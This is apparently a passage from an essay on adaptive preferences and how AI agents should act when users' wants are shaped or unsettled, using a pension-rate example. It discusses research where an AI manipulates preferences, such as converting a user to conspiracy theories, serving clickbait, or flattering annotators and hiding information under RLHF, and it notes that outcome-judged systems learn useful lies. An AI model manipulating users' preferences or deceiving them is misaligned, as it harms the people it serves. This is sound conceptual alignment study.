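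Dale Dorsey goes further than Bruckner and argues that the fact that a preference is adaptive is no reason in itself to discount it. If a preference for dirty water is a bad guide to what benefits someone, it should be just as bad a guide when the person who has it grew up with every option. If he is right, an AI agent would not have to investigate how its user formed her preferences, which it could rarely do well anyway. But it would still need either a standard of well-being or a better account of what people really prefer to decide which preferences are bad guides.

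Discounting a preference as adapted can also be disrespectful. Nondisabled people often assume that a disabled person who says she is happy has only adapted to her disability. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argued in 2009 that this begs the question. If a deaf user tells a medical agent that she doesn't want treatment to restore her hearing, and the agent discounts her answer as adaptation, it assumes that deafness is bad for her, which is what she disputes. Her answer is also better informed than most hearing people's, since she knows what being deaf is like.

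Khader, who supports intervening in some cases, warns about similar mistakes in judging poor people. One is "psychologizing the structural", which means blaming someone's attitudes for a choice she made only because her options were bad. Another is treating flourishing as a single quantity, so that a mother who skips meals to pay for her daughter's schooling appears not to care about her health. An outsider can also mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for a failure to live well. An AI system that serves users in many countries and knows them mostly through short messages could easily make all these mistakes.

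David Enoch offers a narrower standard. In a 2020 article about consent, he accepts that adaptive preferences may be irrational but doubts that this matters much politically, since people are entitled to make many irrational choices. He instead asks whether injustice shaped the preference in a way that makes it no longer the person's own. Suppose two women have given up on becoming singers, one because she has a poor voice and the other because the only music school refused women. Both have adapted their preferences, but only the second case raises Enoch's worry.

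Enoch's account explains why Jayamma's acceptance of lower pay seems more troubling than Nussbaum's loss of interest in opera. But it requires a theory of justice, and people disagree about justice at least as much as about flourishing. It would also be little help with someone whose expectations fell because of a drought that was nobody's fault. Enoch can leave that case aside because he is mainly asking when a person's consent should count, but an agent that is supposed to benefit that person has to deal with it.

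### Asking what people would want

The usual solution is to replace what people want now with what they would want under better conditions. The economist John Harsanyi proposed a version of this in 1982. He thought that only a person's own preferences could determine what was good for her, but that her "true" preferences were the ones that counted. These are the preferences she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible, and was in the state of mind best suited to rational choice.

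Sometimes the first condition is enough on its own. Vasanti was wrong about her family, and Rosa may not know that the law is on her side. An agent that corrects those beliefs imposes none of its own values beyond assuming that people would rather choose with true beliefs.

The last condition, that the person be in a good state of mind for choosing, requires much more. Nussbaum points out that Vasanti was afraid of her husband, and that Jayamma was used to thinking women had to live with unequal control of money. Neither seems to have met the condition. But if the right state of mind requires freedom from fear, no deference to a traditional hierarchy and a sense of one's own worth, the procedure already contains much of what Nussbaum wanted from her list. Someone who thinks wives should defer to their husbands would reject those requirements. Harsanyi also excludes sadism, envy, resentment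 and malice from the preferences that count, which is openly a moral decision.

The philosopher Richard Brandt tried to avoid such additions. In 1979, he defined a rational desire as one that would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly considers the facts without any evaluative language, rewards or pressure from authorities. He expected this to remove an aversion to collecting garbage or to marrying someone of another race, because people learn these aversions from their culture rather than from experience. Nussbaum answers that children also learn from their culture to hate cruelty and love free speech. A method that removes attitudes learned this way would therefore remove good ones along with prejudices, unless someone first decided which attitudes were prejudices.

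Another of Brandt's examples would matter to a pension agent. A man who grew up poor during the Depression became wealthy but was so obsessed with saving for old age that he bought secondhand clothes and ate stale bread, which distressed his family. Brandt thought that early deprivation had exaggerated the man's desire for money, and that the desire would shrink if he understood its origin. Perhaps it would, but an agent couldn't call the desire exaggerated beforehand without some idea of how much a man in his position ought to save.

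The same difficulty arises when the agent widens someone's options instead of examining her reasons. Nussbaum quotes Lila Datania, a vegetable vendor in Ahmedabad who made videos for a women's organization. Datania said that poor women gained the confidence to try health work after seeing women like themselves do it. Videos could also teach women to stay in the house all day, and this would change their preferences just as much. Nussbaum says that we call only the first change a correction because we already value self-respect and economic independence.

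Suppose the agent asks what the employee who wanted 3% would want if she knew more. After an hour with a seventy-five-year-old who can't afford heating, she might say 10%. After an hour going over her own rent, childcare and grocery bills, she might say 4%. Both hours would give her true and relevant information. The agent could give her both, but it would still have to decide how long to spend on each and how vividly to present it. If she then said 7%, that number would partly reflect those decisions.

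A defender can reply that the employee should choose the conditions herself, for instance by naming someone whose advice she trusts. That would often work well, and it would keep the agent's own judgment out of much of the process. But it fails in the cases that matter most, because a woman who has learned to defer to her husband may name him.

The repair can still be useful. If Rosa would want the full $1,200 under every reasonable set of conditions, the agent doesn't need to choose among them. An agent could test this by varying the information and checking whether the answer changes. If it does, the choice of conditions helps decide the outcome, and someone has to defend that choice on grounds other than the person's preferences.

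### Humans serving ants

In the cases so far, the person could understand the better option once someone described it. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer (2026) asks what happens when she can't. He is interested in an AI as far beyond people as people are beyond ants, so he imagines humans who serve ants as the ants themselves would want. The humans describe their work in seven short memoirs.

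In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ant colonies and kill anteaters with spears. When the ants start dying of a disease, the humans don't know what to do, because nobody had assigned them to study disease. They carry on with their tasks and feel they are doing them well. In the second memoir, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed enormous numbers of them and release each one next to a colony, where they can spear it.

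The next three groups do study disease and identify the fungus killing the ants, but colonies die in all three cases. One group still does only the old jobs. Another is allowed only to give the ants information, and can't explain infection to them. The third is allowed to do only things that an ant would recognize, so it can steer an infected ant away from its colony but can't use an antifungal drug.

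This is Rosa's problem in a more extreme form. The ants never ask for a drug, so humans who respond only to their requests will never make one. The ants already behave as though they want to survive, so the fungus doesn't show that they want the wrong things, only that they can't conceive of the means. Humans who served that aim and were free to choose their methods could save the colonies, but the same freedom also permitted the anteater farms.

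In the sixth memoir, the humans may do anything to protect the ants except alter the anthill, which is sacred. They fill other planets with laboratories, while the ants stay on Earth and never learn what a planet is. Perhaps the ants would have liked to settle other worlds in slightly different anthills, but the rule prevents this. Treating the ants' present way of life as the standard therefore limits what they can gain.

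In the seventh memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences takes the usual remedy to an extreme by working out what ants would want if they understood as much as humans do. After much controversy, it decides that some ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the Council has any fact to discover, because an ant that could understand the question would no longer be much like an ant. If the Council gave up and maximized the ants' pleasure minus their pain instead, it would be relying mainly on its own conclusions about what is good for them.

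The women in Andhra Pradesh could try clean water and judge it for themselves, so the program had a check that the Council lacks. Today's assistants mostly deal with cases like the women's. Conitzer suggests that many alignment researchers may have more modest systems in mind than the kind in his story, and says their work can still be valuable for such systems.

### Adaptive preferences in research on AI

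Researchers have done little detailed work applying these ideas to AI. The philosopher Iason Gabriel raised the problem briefly in his 2020 paper *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*. People may want less because they have adapted to their situation and wrongly believe they are not entitled to hope for more. An AI that responds to their preferences could then be acting on data that reflects entrenched discrimination.

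Kanwal and Tran (2026) cite feminist and critical race scholarship on how inequality shapes what people want from work and care, and how willing they are to obey or to stand up for themselves. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue that research on recommender systems, which choose what billions of people see online, lacks a coherent account of which preferences matter for welfare. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) draws on Sen and Nussbaum to propose a different test, which is whether people have meaningful options, understand the consequences, can refuse or leave, can revise their aims, and have a say in governing the systems that structure their choices. Rosa's agent would do poorly on that test if it never told her she could claim more. These works are conceptual and don't measure whether existing assistants do less for people who expect less.

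Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, come closest to a practical proposal, although they don't use Elster's or Sen's terms. One of their examples is *wasta*, the use of personal connections to get jobs and services. In Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt, about nine in ten survey respondents said people commonly got jobs this way. Kazeev and Phan describe such preferences as "rational adaptations to extractive institutions, not character defects". They worry that an AI trained to match those preferences would help people use the system to their advantage and so make it harder to change.

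That survey answer is weak evidence of a preference, since someone can report that connections are common and still hate relying on them. Baber would point out that such a person may use connections only because an honest application gets her nowhere. The worry remains, though, because an AI that learns from what people do would learn to use connections whether or not people like using them.

Kazeev and Phan want developers to train AI to be competent within the limits of being factually accurate, honest and lawful, whatever people prefer. This would help Rosa, because an honest and accurate agent would tell her that her employer owes her $1,200, not $100. It might not help Jayamma, because under their proposal the user's goal generally determines what counts as a competent answer. If Jayamma already knows that the kiln pays men more, considers that normal, and asks only how to carry more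 bricks without hurting her back, an agent could give her accurate, honest and lawful advice about lifting and never mention her pay.

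## Judging an AI that changes what people want

Jayamma got used to low pay before any AI was involved, but an AI can also create the conditions its user gets used to. Suppose the employee leans slightly toward keeping her 3% rate, but her agent misreads her and enters 8%. Her monthly take-home pay falls by $200. She misses the money at first, but within a few months she has found a cheaper gym and begun to enjoy watching the fund grow. When the agent asks a year later whether 8% suits her, she says yes and means it. Her answer looks like a settled preference for 8%, so the agent starts saving more for her elsewhere too.

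After a year at 3%, she might have approved of that rate instead. If she would have approved of either rate once she was used to it, her approval is no evidence that the agent chose the better one.

Research that Kanwal and Tran review makes this loop plausible. After choosing between two things, people often come to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, most often when their first preference was weak or uncertain. People in those studies made their own choices, so the findings are only indirect evidence about choices an agent makes for someone. But the employee would have a year to adjust, whereas the analysts in Anthropic's trial adopted an agent's views in a single session.

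Anyone who judges the agent by her preferences has to choose between those she had at the start of the year, when she would have turned down 8%, and those she has at the end, when she would defend it.

### A model of changing preferences

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, begin with a similar problem. Alice tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to forget that and order her a burger. Their model of such cases has five parts:

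- the possible states *s* of the outside world, such as the current pension rate
- the person's possible cognitive states θ, which include her beliefs and moods as well as her preferences
- the actions *a* that the AI can take
- a transition rule, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of each new world state and cognitive state after an action
- a reward function R_θ for each cognitive state, which scores every step as she would evaluate it in that state.

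Standard models of this type have a single reward function that the AI can't affect. Here the AI's actions can change the person's preferences, θ, and the same step can score high under one θ and low under another. If one policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best under every θ the person could reach, it doesn't matter which θ the designer uses. Otherwise the designer needs a measure, U, that scores a whole course of events, including the changes in the person.

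The model also needs a baseline. Carroll and colleagues say that an AI influences someone if her cognitive states develop differently than they would have if the AI had done nothing.

### Two years of pension contributions

Suppose the employee gives a year at each rate a score out of 10, and her scores change after she has spent a year at 8%.

| Her view | A year at 3% | A year at 8% |
|---|---|---|
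| At the start | 6 | 3 |
| After a year at 8% | 2 | 8 |

One policy leaves her at 3% for two years, and her view doesn't change. The other enters 8% for both years, and her view changes after the first year.

| Yardstick | Leave at 3% | Raise to 8% | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her view at the start | 6 + 6 = 12 | 3 + 3 = 6 | Leave |
| Her view during each year | 6 + 6 = 12 | 3 + 8 = 11 | Leave |
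| Her view at the end | 6 + 6 = 12 | 8 + 8 = 16 | Raise |
| Only changes that both views approve | Allowed | Her first view objects | Leave |

Adding a third year changes the second row to 18 against 19, so raising the rate now scores higher on the yardstick based on her view during each year. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases with two possible views, where a person who changes views can't change back. If the new view brings a higher long-run average reward than the person could get without changing, then changing the person scores higher on this yardstick whenever the AI plans far enough ahead.

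The second and third rows also compare scores from different views as if they were on the same scale. Doubling both of her later scores wouldn't change which policy she prefers later, since 8% would still beat 3%. But it would raise the total for 8% in the second row from 11 to 19 and reverse the result. The first and last rows avoid this problem because they compare the two policies' scores only within each view.

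All four yardsticks assume that she can rank the rates at the start. If she can't, her first view favors neither policy, and only the view that the agent produced favors one. The rule that both views must approve the change then blocks it if approval means favoring it, but allows it if approval means only not objecting.

### How the yardsticks fail

Carroll and colleagues compared eight criteria on small invented examples. In one, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist. At first, Bob scores each step in which he is shown them at −100 and each step in which he is left alone at 10. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, he scores being shown them at 100. If each step is judged by his view at the time, three steps total 100 for converting him and 30 for leaving him alone. Judging by his final view favors conversion even with only one step.

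Judging the AI by a person's initial preferences protects Bob only if he starts out skeptical. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, then under this standard the AI should keep him one, and should even convert him back if he loses interest. The standard can also favor changing someone. Derek, in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his original ambition encourages him to become a poet and then keeps him at it, even though he now gives every step a score of −10.

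Three other standards try to fix these problems. The AI could use the views the person would have developed without it, which lets Bob grow but still turns Derek into an unhappy poet. It could look only one step ahead, but then a news service would serve clickbait, because readers enjoy it briefly before they become disillusioned. Or the designer could declare one view right, which requires an explicit value judgment.

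The two remaining yardsticks are more cautious. Under one, the AI may do whatever scores best at each moment as long as it leaves the person's views developing exactly as they would have without it. In most of the examples, this allows it to do nothing at all. The other is the unanimity rule from the pension example. A policy passes only if

expected total under R_θ ≥ expected total of doing nothing under R_θ, for every reachable θ.

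Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that no other policy beats from every point of view. This rule lets a tutor change a student in ways that all her possible selves would welcome, but it allows only inaction for Bob and Derek. It isn't perfectly safe either. In one example, it allows an AI to make a man named Charlie more anxious about dehydration so that he drinks more water, and Carroll and colleagues are unsure whether that is acceptable.

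Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight yardsticks either lead to undesirable influence or make the AI too cautious. Their examples show that each yardstick can fail, but are too small and artificial to show how often. They also had to judge which influence was undesirable, and they acknowledge that readers may disagree.

An example that is harder to dismiss involves Diana, who is tired and scrolling through her phone when her AI personal trainer considers nudging her to exercise. She doesn't want a nudge now, but once she has worked out she will be glad of it and want more. Carroll and colleagues gave Diana the same scores and transitions as Bob. Many people would accept the nudge and reject the conspiracy theories, yet the two cases come out the same under any measure that uses only those numbers. A designer could add that Bob ends up with false beliefs and Diana ends up healthier.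 Both facts seem relevant, but counting them would be the designer's own judgment.

Keswani and colleagues come to the same question from their kidney study, and ask whether an AI should follow a person's earlier answer, the later one, an average or none of these. They distinguish new values from fatigue, but that doesn't help with Bob, whose new values may be sincere.

Existing training methods roughly apply some of these yardsticks. Recommender systems that learn from clicks over time judge each item by the user's view when she clicks. In RLHF, annotators usually judge an answer after reading all of it, which is close to using their final view, so a model could score well by flattering them or hiding information. The RLHF comparison is loose because it treats an annotator's reaction to a single answer as a change in what she prefers.

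### Five conditions for acceptable change

Kanwal and Tran expect the unanimity rule to lead to inaction in many real situations. They regard influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable, so they propose to govern how preferences develop, which they call "Constructive Alignment". Their model divides a person's preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. The AI tries to improve its estimate of the person's well-being, but only in ways that meet five conditions.

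| Condition | What it requires | What it takes to be good or authoritative |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The AI limits conflict between the layers | Inner harmony |
| Reflective endorsement | She supports what happened when she looks back | Her final view |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences stay near a baseline path | The baseline path |
| Epistemic integrity | The AI doesn't increase factual errors behind her preferences | True beliefs |
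| Empowerment under uncertainty | The AI keeps her options open when it is unsure what she wants | Freedom to choose later |

The middle three are mostly procedural. Once someone has fixed the date for looking back, the baseline and the standard of evidence, an auditor could check them without deciding what is good for the employee. The other two name specific goods, harmony and open options. Harmony isn't always desirable. Jayamma's modest wants may have fitted her idea of a woman's place, and encouraging her to expect more would have disturbed that harmony. Kanwal and Tran also suggest restoring harmony by adjusting practical goals to serve deeper commitments, which gives those commitments priority. People sometimes want to close off options. A pension, for example, works partly because it is hard to spend early.

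The procedural conditions still depend on choices that her preferences may not settle. Reflective endorsement uses her final view, so by itself it would approve of the habituation loop. Bounded influence could restrain the loop, but only relative to a baseline. For each time t, let Δ(t) be the distance between her expected preferences under the AI and under the baseline. The condition is that

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every t.

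Here B is the total influence allowed, and δ limits how far her preferences are from the baseline at any time. δ is meant to limit how fast they change, but it doesn't account for how quickly they got there. Lasting changes also count heavily toward the total. If the AI persuades her once that 4% is better than 3%, and she still thinks so ten years later, that one percentage point has counted ten times. A one-year enthusiasm for 13% would use up just as much of B.

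The baseline can be a world with minimal intervention or, for an AI tutor, what a human tutor would have done. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing path involves discrimination, addiction or violence, because protecting the person's agency may then require the AI to intervene. Deciding which paths are harmful in this way requires a first-order judgment, and so does part of the AI's basic aim, because Kanwal and Tran define well-being to include objective flourishing as well as satisfied preferences.

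They don't claim their five conditions are the only correct ones, and they say the tolerances and baselines reflect normative commitments. Making these commitments explicit is useful because a critic can then dispute a particular value of B. But they haven't tested the conditions, and an AI would have to estimate most of the quantities from conversations and clicks.

### When society's norms shift

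An AI can also fail someone by keeping her preferences from changing. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a society in which everyone has a personal assistant and the values that serve people well keep changing. If people started living to 100, for instance, saving 3% would suit fewer of them, but an assistant that had known the employee for years might keep treating her as someone who saves 3%.

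Each simulated user has values v, her assistant has a model m of those values, and e stands for the values that fit present conditions. Leaving out chance and the influence of friends, the updates at each step are

new m = (1 − λ)m + λv

new v = v + α(m − v) + k(e − v).

The assistant learns about the user at rate λ, and she learns from her surroundings at rate k. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but in practice it measures how strongly the assistant pulls her back toward its picture of her, which is always somewhat out of date. If e moves at a steady speed, her values end up trailing it by

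speed × (α + λ) / (λk).

With the default settings (α and λ both 0.1, k = 0.05 and a speed of 0.002), the gap is 0.08. Without the assistant's pull, it would be 0.04. Raising α to 0.5 increases the gap to 0.24, but if the assistant also learned five times as fast, the gap would return to 0.08.

The simulations, most of which had 1,000 users and 60 dimensions of value, gave similar results. Stronger alignment lowered users' final well-being and slowed their recovery after a sudden shift in norms. In a smaller test with an extreme shift, users with α at 0.1 recovered quickly, while those with α at 0.5 stayed badly adapted. They also kept using their assistants heavily, because in this model people trust an assistant that agrees with them. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap".

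The damage can spread if norms partly follow what people value. Under the formula for this version, when institutions respond to the population as fast as people learn from their surroundings, norms move at half the speed that outside forces alone would produce. With α equal to λ, the speed falls to a third.

These results depend heavily on how the model measures well-being. It uses how close a user and her assistant are to e, so when e keeps moving, anything that holds her back must make her worse off. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes norms move in a good direction. If a society began to abandon human rights, an assistant might protect people by holding them to their old values.

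The proposed remedy relies on the same assumption. The assistant would weaken its pull, and perhaps learn faster, whenever the user's values were far from e. In a simulation, this freed a user whom a fixed α of 0.8 had trapped. But a real assistant would have to estimate e, which means judging which values suit present conditions. It could update its picture of the user faster without making that judgment, but it would then also be quicker to record whatever she had just got used to.

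### Transformative experience and changing selves

Philosophers have studied this problem as a question about people's own decisions. L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience*, imagines a person with a one-time chance to become a vampire who drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. The person's friends and family have all become vampires and say it is the best thing ever. Their enthusiasm is hard to use as evidence, because they now judge vampire life as vampires.

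Such cases involve two kinds of change. An experience transforms someone epistemically if it teaches her what something is like and she couldn't have learned this any other way. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives Paul's example of tasting durian, a fruit that people reportedly either love or despise. An experience transforms her personally if it changes her core preferences or goals, as falling in love can, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*. Epistemic change makes it hard to judge by her view beforehand, because she can't yet know how good the new experience would be for her. Relying on her view afterward is also a problem if the change is personal, because the experience itself produced that view.

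Bykvist (2015), in *Transformative Experience*, summarizes Paul's answer: such a choice can be rational if the person values finding out what the new life is like, whether it turns out good or bad. That may suit someone considering having a child, but few people would raise their pension contributions out of curiosity. Still, the change needn't be dramatic. *Expanding transformative experience* (Carel and Kidd, 2019) argues that many transformative experiences build up gradually. Years of small suggestions from an assistant might change a person in the same way.

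Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, asks whether a decision should rest on past values, current values, future values or some mixture. He wrote the book after a long period of trying to decide whether to adopt a child. Pettigrew treats himself as a collective of different selves with different values, and his theory gives each of them a weight. In a simplified version of the pension example, let w be the weight of the employee's first view and 1 − w the weight of her later one. Over two years, her first view gives 12 to staying at 3% and 6 to moving to 8%, while her later view gives them 4 and 16. Moving to 8% is better if

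6w + 16(1 − w) > 12w + 4(1 − w), or w < 2/3.

With equal weights, the agent should therefore raise her rate. This again requires putting the two views on a common scale, and someone has to set the weight w. She could set it herself, but she might choose a different w after a year at 8%. Tomašev and colleagues use Pettigrew's theory to criticize assistants that learn only from a user's history, because they give all the weight to the user's past selves.

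Pettigrew, like Hausman, saw that the test "as judged by themselves" is unreliable when a nudge shapes the preferences that people use to judge it. In a later paper, he looks for a replacement. According to Carroll and colleagues, he proposes that people should approve of the nudge both before and after it. Carroll and colleagues' unanimity rule extends this idea to an AI that acts many times. The rule needs no weights, but it forbids any change that the employee doesn't approve of at first, so her agent would have to leave her at 3% even if she would be glad of 8% for the rest of her life.

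## Rules for acting without a preference, and the value in each

Requiring the employee's approval before and after a change restricts what her agent may do, but it doesn't determine which rate the agent should enter when she has no view. Judges have long faced a similar problem when people dispute something their contract leaves out.

### How courts fill gaps in contracts

When a buyer and a seller of goods omit the price, American law supplies a reasonable one. When they omit the quantity, a court will usually refuse to enforce the contract. In 1989, the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner proposed a distinction that explains this difference. A majority default is the term that most people in that situation would have agreed on, so supplying it saves them the trouble of writing it down. A penalty default is a term that at least one side would dislike. *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance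 Law* (Boardman, 2013) explains that its purpose is to make people reveal information by writing a term of their own. The buyer and seller know the quantity they intended and the court doesn't, so the threat of having no contract pushes them to write it down.

Scholars have argued over which legal rules, if any, are penalty defaults. Stone argues in *Democratic Defaults* that courts refuse to fill some gaps to hand the decision back to the parties rather than to punish them.

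An employer could use a penalty default by setting the contribution rate at 60%. Someone who earns $4,000 a month would have $2,400 deducted, so nearly everyone would quickly choose another rate. This works well for an employee who already intends to save as much as her employer matches. An employee with no rate in mind would also pick a number, but it wouldn't reveal a preference. The penalty also does the most harm to people who never open their mail.

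Stone points out that when a court refuses to fill a gap in a contract, it is neutral about what the missing term should be, but it leaves the parties with no contract at all, which may be the one thing they both wanted to avoid. In *Varney v. Ditmars* (1916), an employer had promised an architect a "fair share" of his profits, and New York's highest court declined to work out what that was. Leaving the pension box blank is neutral only in the same limited sense. By contrast, a court filled the gap in a 1990 case, where a shipping company and a steelmaker had invested heavily in a long-term contract when its pricing mechanism failed. The court set a price within the range of past seasons and ordered them to negotiate prices for later seasons.

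### Can AI find the missing term?

*Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) describes three reasons parties leave a term out of a contract. They may have agreed on it but found it too expensive to write down, they may never have thought about it, or they may have disagreed and put off resolving it. Arbel and Hoffman call only the last a "true gap", because there is no shared preference to recover. An employee who can't rank security against space has a similar gap, except that the conflict is between her own preferences.

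Arbel and Hoffman tested how well readers can infer a missing term from the rest of a contract. They hid one negotiated term in each of three real contracts, described a dispute about it, and asked readers to pick the right outcome from four. Laypeople were right 55% of the time, lawyers and judges 59%, and six AI models 88%. The models did about as well on 119 more recent contracts. The models were nearly always right when the hidden term was commercially normal, but only about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual. Given just a contract's title, they scored 68%, so much of their success came from knowing what such contracts usually contain.

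In every case, though, the parties had agreed on the hidden term, so the experiment shows that models are good at recovering a decision somebody made. Arbel and Hoffman argue that the same is probably true of many terms the parties never wrote but might have, which their experiment couldn't check. An agent with the employee's bank records might guess the rate she chose years ago and forgot. If she never chose one, the agent could still produce a plausible number, but there would be no choice to check it against.

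In 2018, the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield applied the idea of incomplete contracts to AI. A designer can't specify everything an AI should do, just as parties can't write a complete contract. Human contracts work anyway because law and culture supply implied terms, and the two proposed research on AI that could draw on such terms as people do. A human clerk helping with a pension form knows without a written rule that he shouldn't pick the fund that pays him a commission. An AI agent could learn this too. But no custom determines whether the client should save 5% or 8%, and existing customs may favor the powerful. Stone warns courts against filling a gap with the market price when one side dominates the market, because that price may reflect the dominant side's interests.

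### Seven rules for one form

Suppose the employee can't rank the rates between 4% and 10%. She has 100 colleagues on similar pay. Sixty have no children at home and save 8%. The other forty have children at home, as she does, and save 4%.

| Rule | What the agent needs | What it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Ask her | Her time and a question | Whatever she answers |
| Copy similar people | Colleagues' rates and a definition of "similar" | 8% or 4% |
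| Predict her informed choice | A model of her and a selection of facts | Anything from 4% to 10%, depending on the facts |
| Follow a standard of welfare | A theory of what is good for people | A high rate if security matters most, a low one if the years with her children do |
| Follow the norms of its role | Agreed standards for pension assistants | 8%, if the standards put old age first |
| Keep her options open | A forecast of what each rate rules out | 4% or 10%, depending on which options count |
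| Draw lots | A list of acceptable rates | Each whole rate with a chance of 1 in 7 |

The agent could also keep the 3% already on the form, which gives the decision to whoever put it there.

### Asking, and choosing not to choose

Asking her brings in outside values even though the answer is hers, because the agent has to decide what to ask. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) observes that a system could ask someone to make infinitely many comparisons, and that it can't choose among them without some theory of what people value. For example, to find out whether a person cares about integrity, it might ask whether she would tell a truth that hurts a friend. A designer would think of that question only if he already knew what integrity involves. Similarly, "Could you manage on $320 less a month?" and "What would you like to live on at seventy?" are both fair questions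 about an 8% rate, but the first makes her think about her current budget and the second about her old age.

She may also not want to be asked. Sunstein (2014) argues in *Active Choosing or Default Rules?* that people sometimes choose not to choose, and that insisting they decide anyway is a form of paternalism. He favors a default when the subject is complex and unfamiliar, because choosing is hard work and mistakes can be serious. He favors asking when people understand the subject and their situations differ. Pensions are unfamiliar to most people and their situations differ a great deal, so his advice supports both policies here.

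In *Choosing Not to Choose*, Sunstein (2014) adds that the answer depends largely on the burden of deciding and the harm from a wrong decision. Goldin and Reck's threshold for forcing a choice rests on the same trade-off. Sunstein counts the chance to learn and to develop one's own values as a benefit of choosing. He also reports that most people preferred choosing for themselves to "predictive shopping", which relies on data about their past choices. Attitudes may have changed since then, as millions of people have set up shopping agents, although they still rarely let the agents buy anything.

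The agent could ask whether she wants to decide at all. If she says no, the agent knows not to ask her to choose, but it still doesn't know what to put in the box.

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, proposes AI modeled on Socrates, which would question people instead of nudging them or telling them what to think. He argues that people in modern life risk being overwhelmed by decisions or handing them to systems that steer their choices, which he calls "autocomplete for life". A Socratic agent might ask the employee what she is saving for and what she would hate to give up, then help her follow her own answers.

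Koralus accepts that even a forced choice can steer people through its wording or the order of its options. But he thinks popular books exaggerate how common such effects are, and that many choices come out about the same across a wide range of equivalent wordings. If so, an agent can ask someone the same question twice in different words and trust an answer that doesn't change. If the answer does change, more questions may help the person form a view, but they will also influence it. Koralus also finds it plausible that treating every choice this way would exhaust people's attention, so a designer has to judge which choices are worth the time.

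Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* gives another reason to ask, even when the agent would have guessed well. Following John Stuart Mill, it compares judgment to a muscle that weakens without use. It cites a study of high-school students who scored 48% higher on practice work with ChatGPT and then 17% lower on exams without it. The result is worrying for schools but is weaker evidence about pensions, because people choose a contribution rate too rarely to get much practice either way. Asking her for the sake of her character also relies on an ideal of self-reliance that a user who says "you pick" may not share.

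### Copying similar people

In the example, copying the most common rate at the company gives 8%, copying the parents gives 4%, and taking the average gives 6.4%, which nobody chose. The data don't determine whether children, age, health or religion should define "similar". Someone has to judge which differences matter for a pension, and that requires some idea of what the pension is for.

This rule fails most clearly for unusual people. Arbel and Hoffman recall a dispute between an Orthodox cantor and a Miami Beach hotel over whether his Passover engagement included a second Seder, which Orthodox practice requires but Reform practice doesn't. A model trained on typical contracts could easily miss that difference. An agent could likewise miss that an employee expects to support her parents, and she might not think to mention it. The colleagues' rates may also come from an old default that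 few of them ever changed, in which case the agent would be copying the payroll vendor's choice.

Stone defends majority defaults without claiming that they suit everyone. She values them because they show people what is typical without settling what is right between these two parties, which gives them a fair starting point for working out their own answer. This is a better argument for copying the majority than the claim that the employee would probably have chosen the same. But it depends on the employee thinking about the choice afterward, so it doesn't support an agent that enters 8% and never mentions it.

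### Predicting an informed choice

The next rule is to enter what she would choose if she knew the facts and made no mistakes. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) argues that AI "choice engines" could help people do this by correcting for missing information and behavioral biases while leaving them free to choose.

Cosmos Institute replies that whoever builds the engine has to decide what counts as a bias. Suppose the employee leans toward a low rate whenever she thinks about her children. That could be present bias, or she could have good reason to value the few years they will live at home. The engine will either correct this tendency or leave it alone, and she will experience either as help. Edelman and colleagues make the same complaint about "full information", which has no meaning until someone decides which information matters.

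Most of this objection doesn't apply when an agent corrects a clear factual mistake, as it could for Rosa. But the employee might know all the facts and still have no view.

### Welfare and aspirations

An agent that follows a standard of welfare can protect people who expect too little, and it can give reasons for what it does. But to rank a savings rate of 4% against one of 8%, it has to favor either present comfort or later security.

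Kazeev and Phan argue that people aspire to AI that is accurate and honest, but reward it in the moment for flattery and agreement. They think developers should train for the aspiration, because they want to avoid relying on either a full theory of the good or the average of what people like. An agent trained this way would tell the employee that 3% is likely to leave her poor, even if she gave it a lower rating for saying so.

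Kazeev and Phan treat honesty as a limit on what an AI may do, rather than as one goal among several, because a system judged only by results would learn to tell useful lies. If higher saving counted as success, an agent could exaggerate the risk of poverty until a person agreed to save 10%. The same limit rules out flattery and well-meant deception.

This risks replacing people's views with the developers' views. When someone says she wants honesty but rewards flattery, a developer has to decide which of the two represents her. Choosing what she says on reflection is reasonable, and many people would endorse it. But Kazeev and Phan also want their limits to hold where people don't endorse them, and they distrust negotiated standards because the negotiators might have bad values. In those cases, users' own aspirations can't justify the limits. The justification has to be the first-order claim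 that accuracy, honesty and the rule of law make societies go better. That claim doesn't come from the users, though it may well be true, and Kazeev and Phan offer historical and psychological evidence for it.

The proposal leaves the goal to the user, so it replaces less than it might seem to. When people disagree about the goal, Kazeev and Phan treat the choice as a legitimate difference in values. Defaults for missing context can follow local convention. So their limits forbid the agent to mislead the user about 4% and 8%, but don't determine which figure it should enter.

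### Norms of the role

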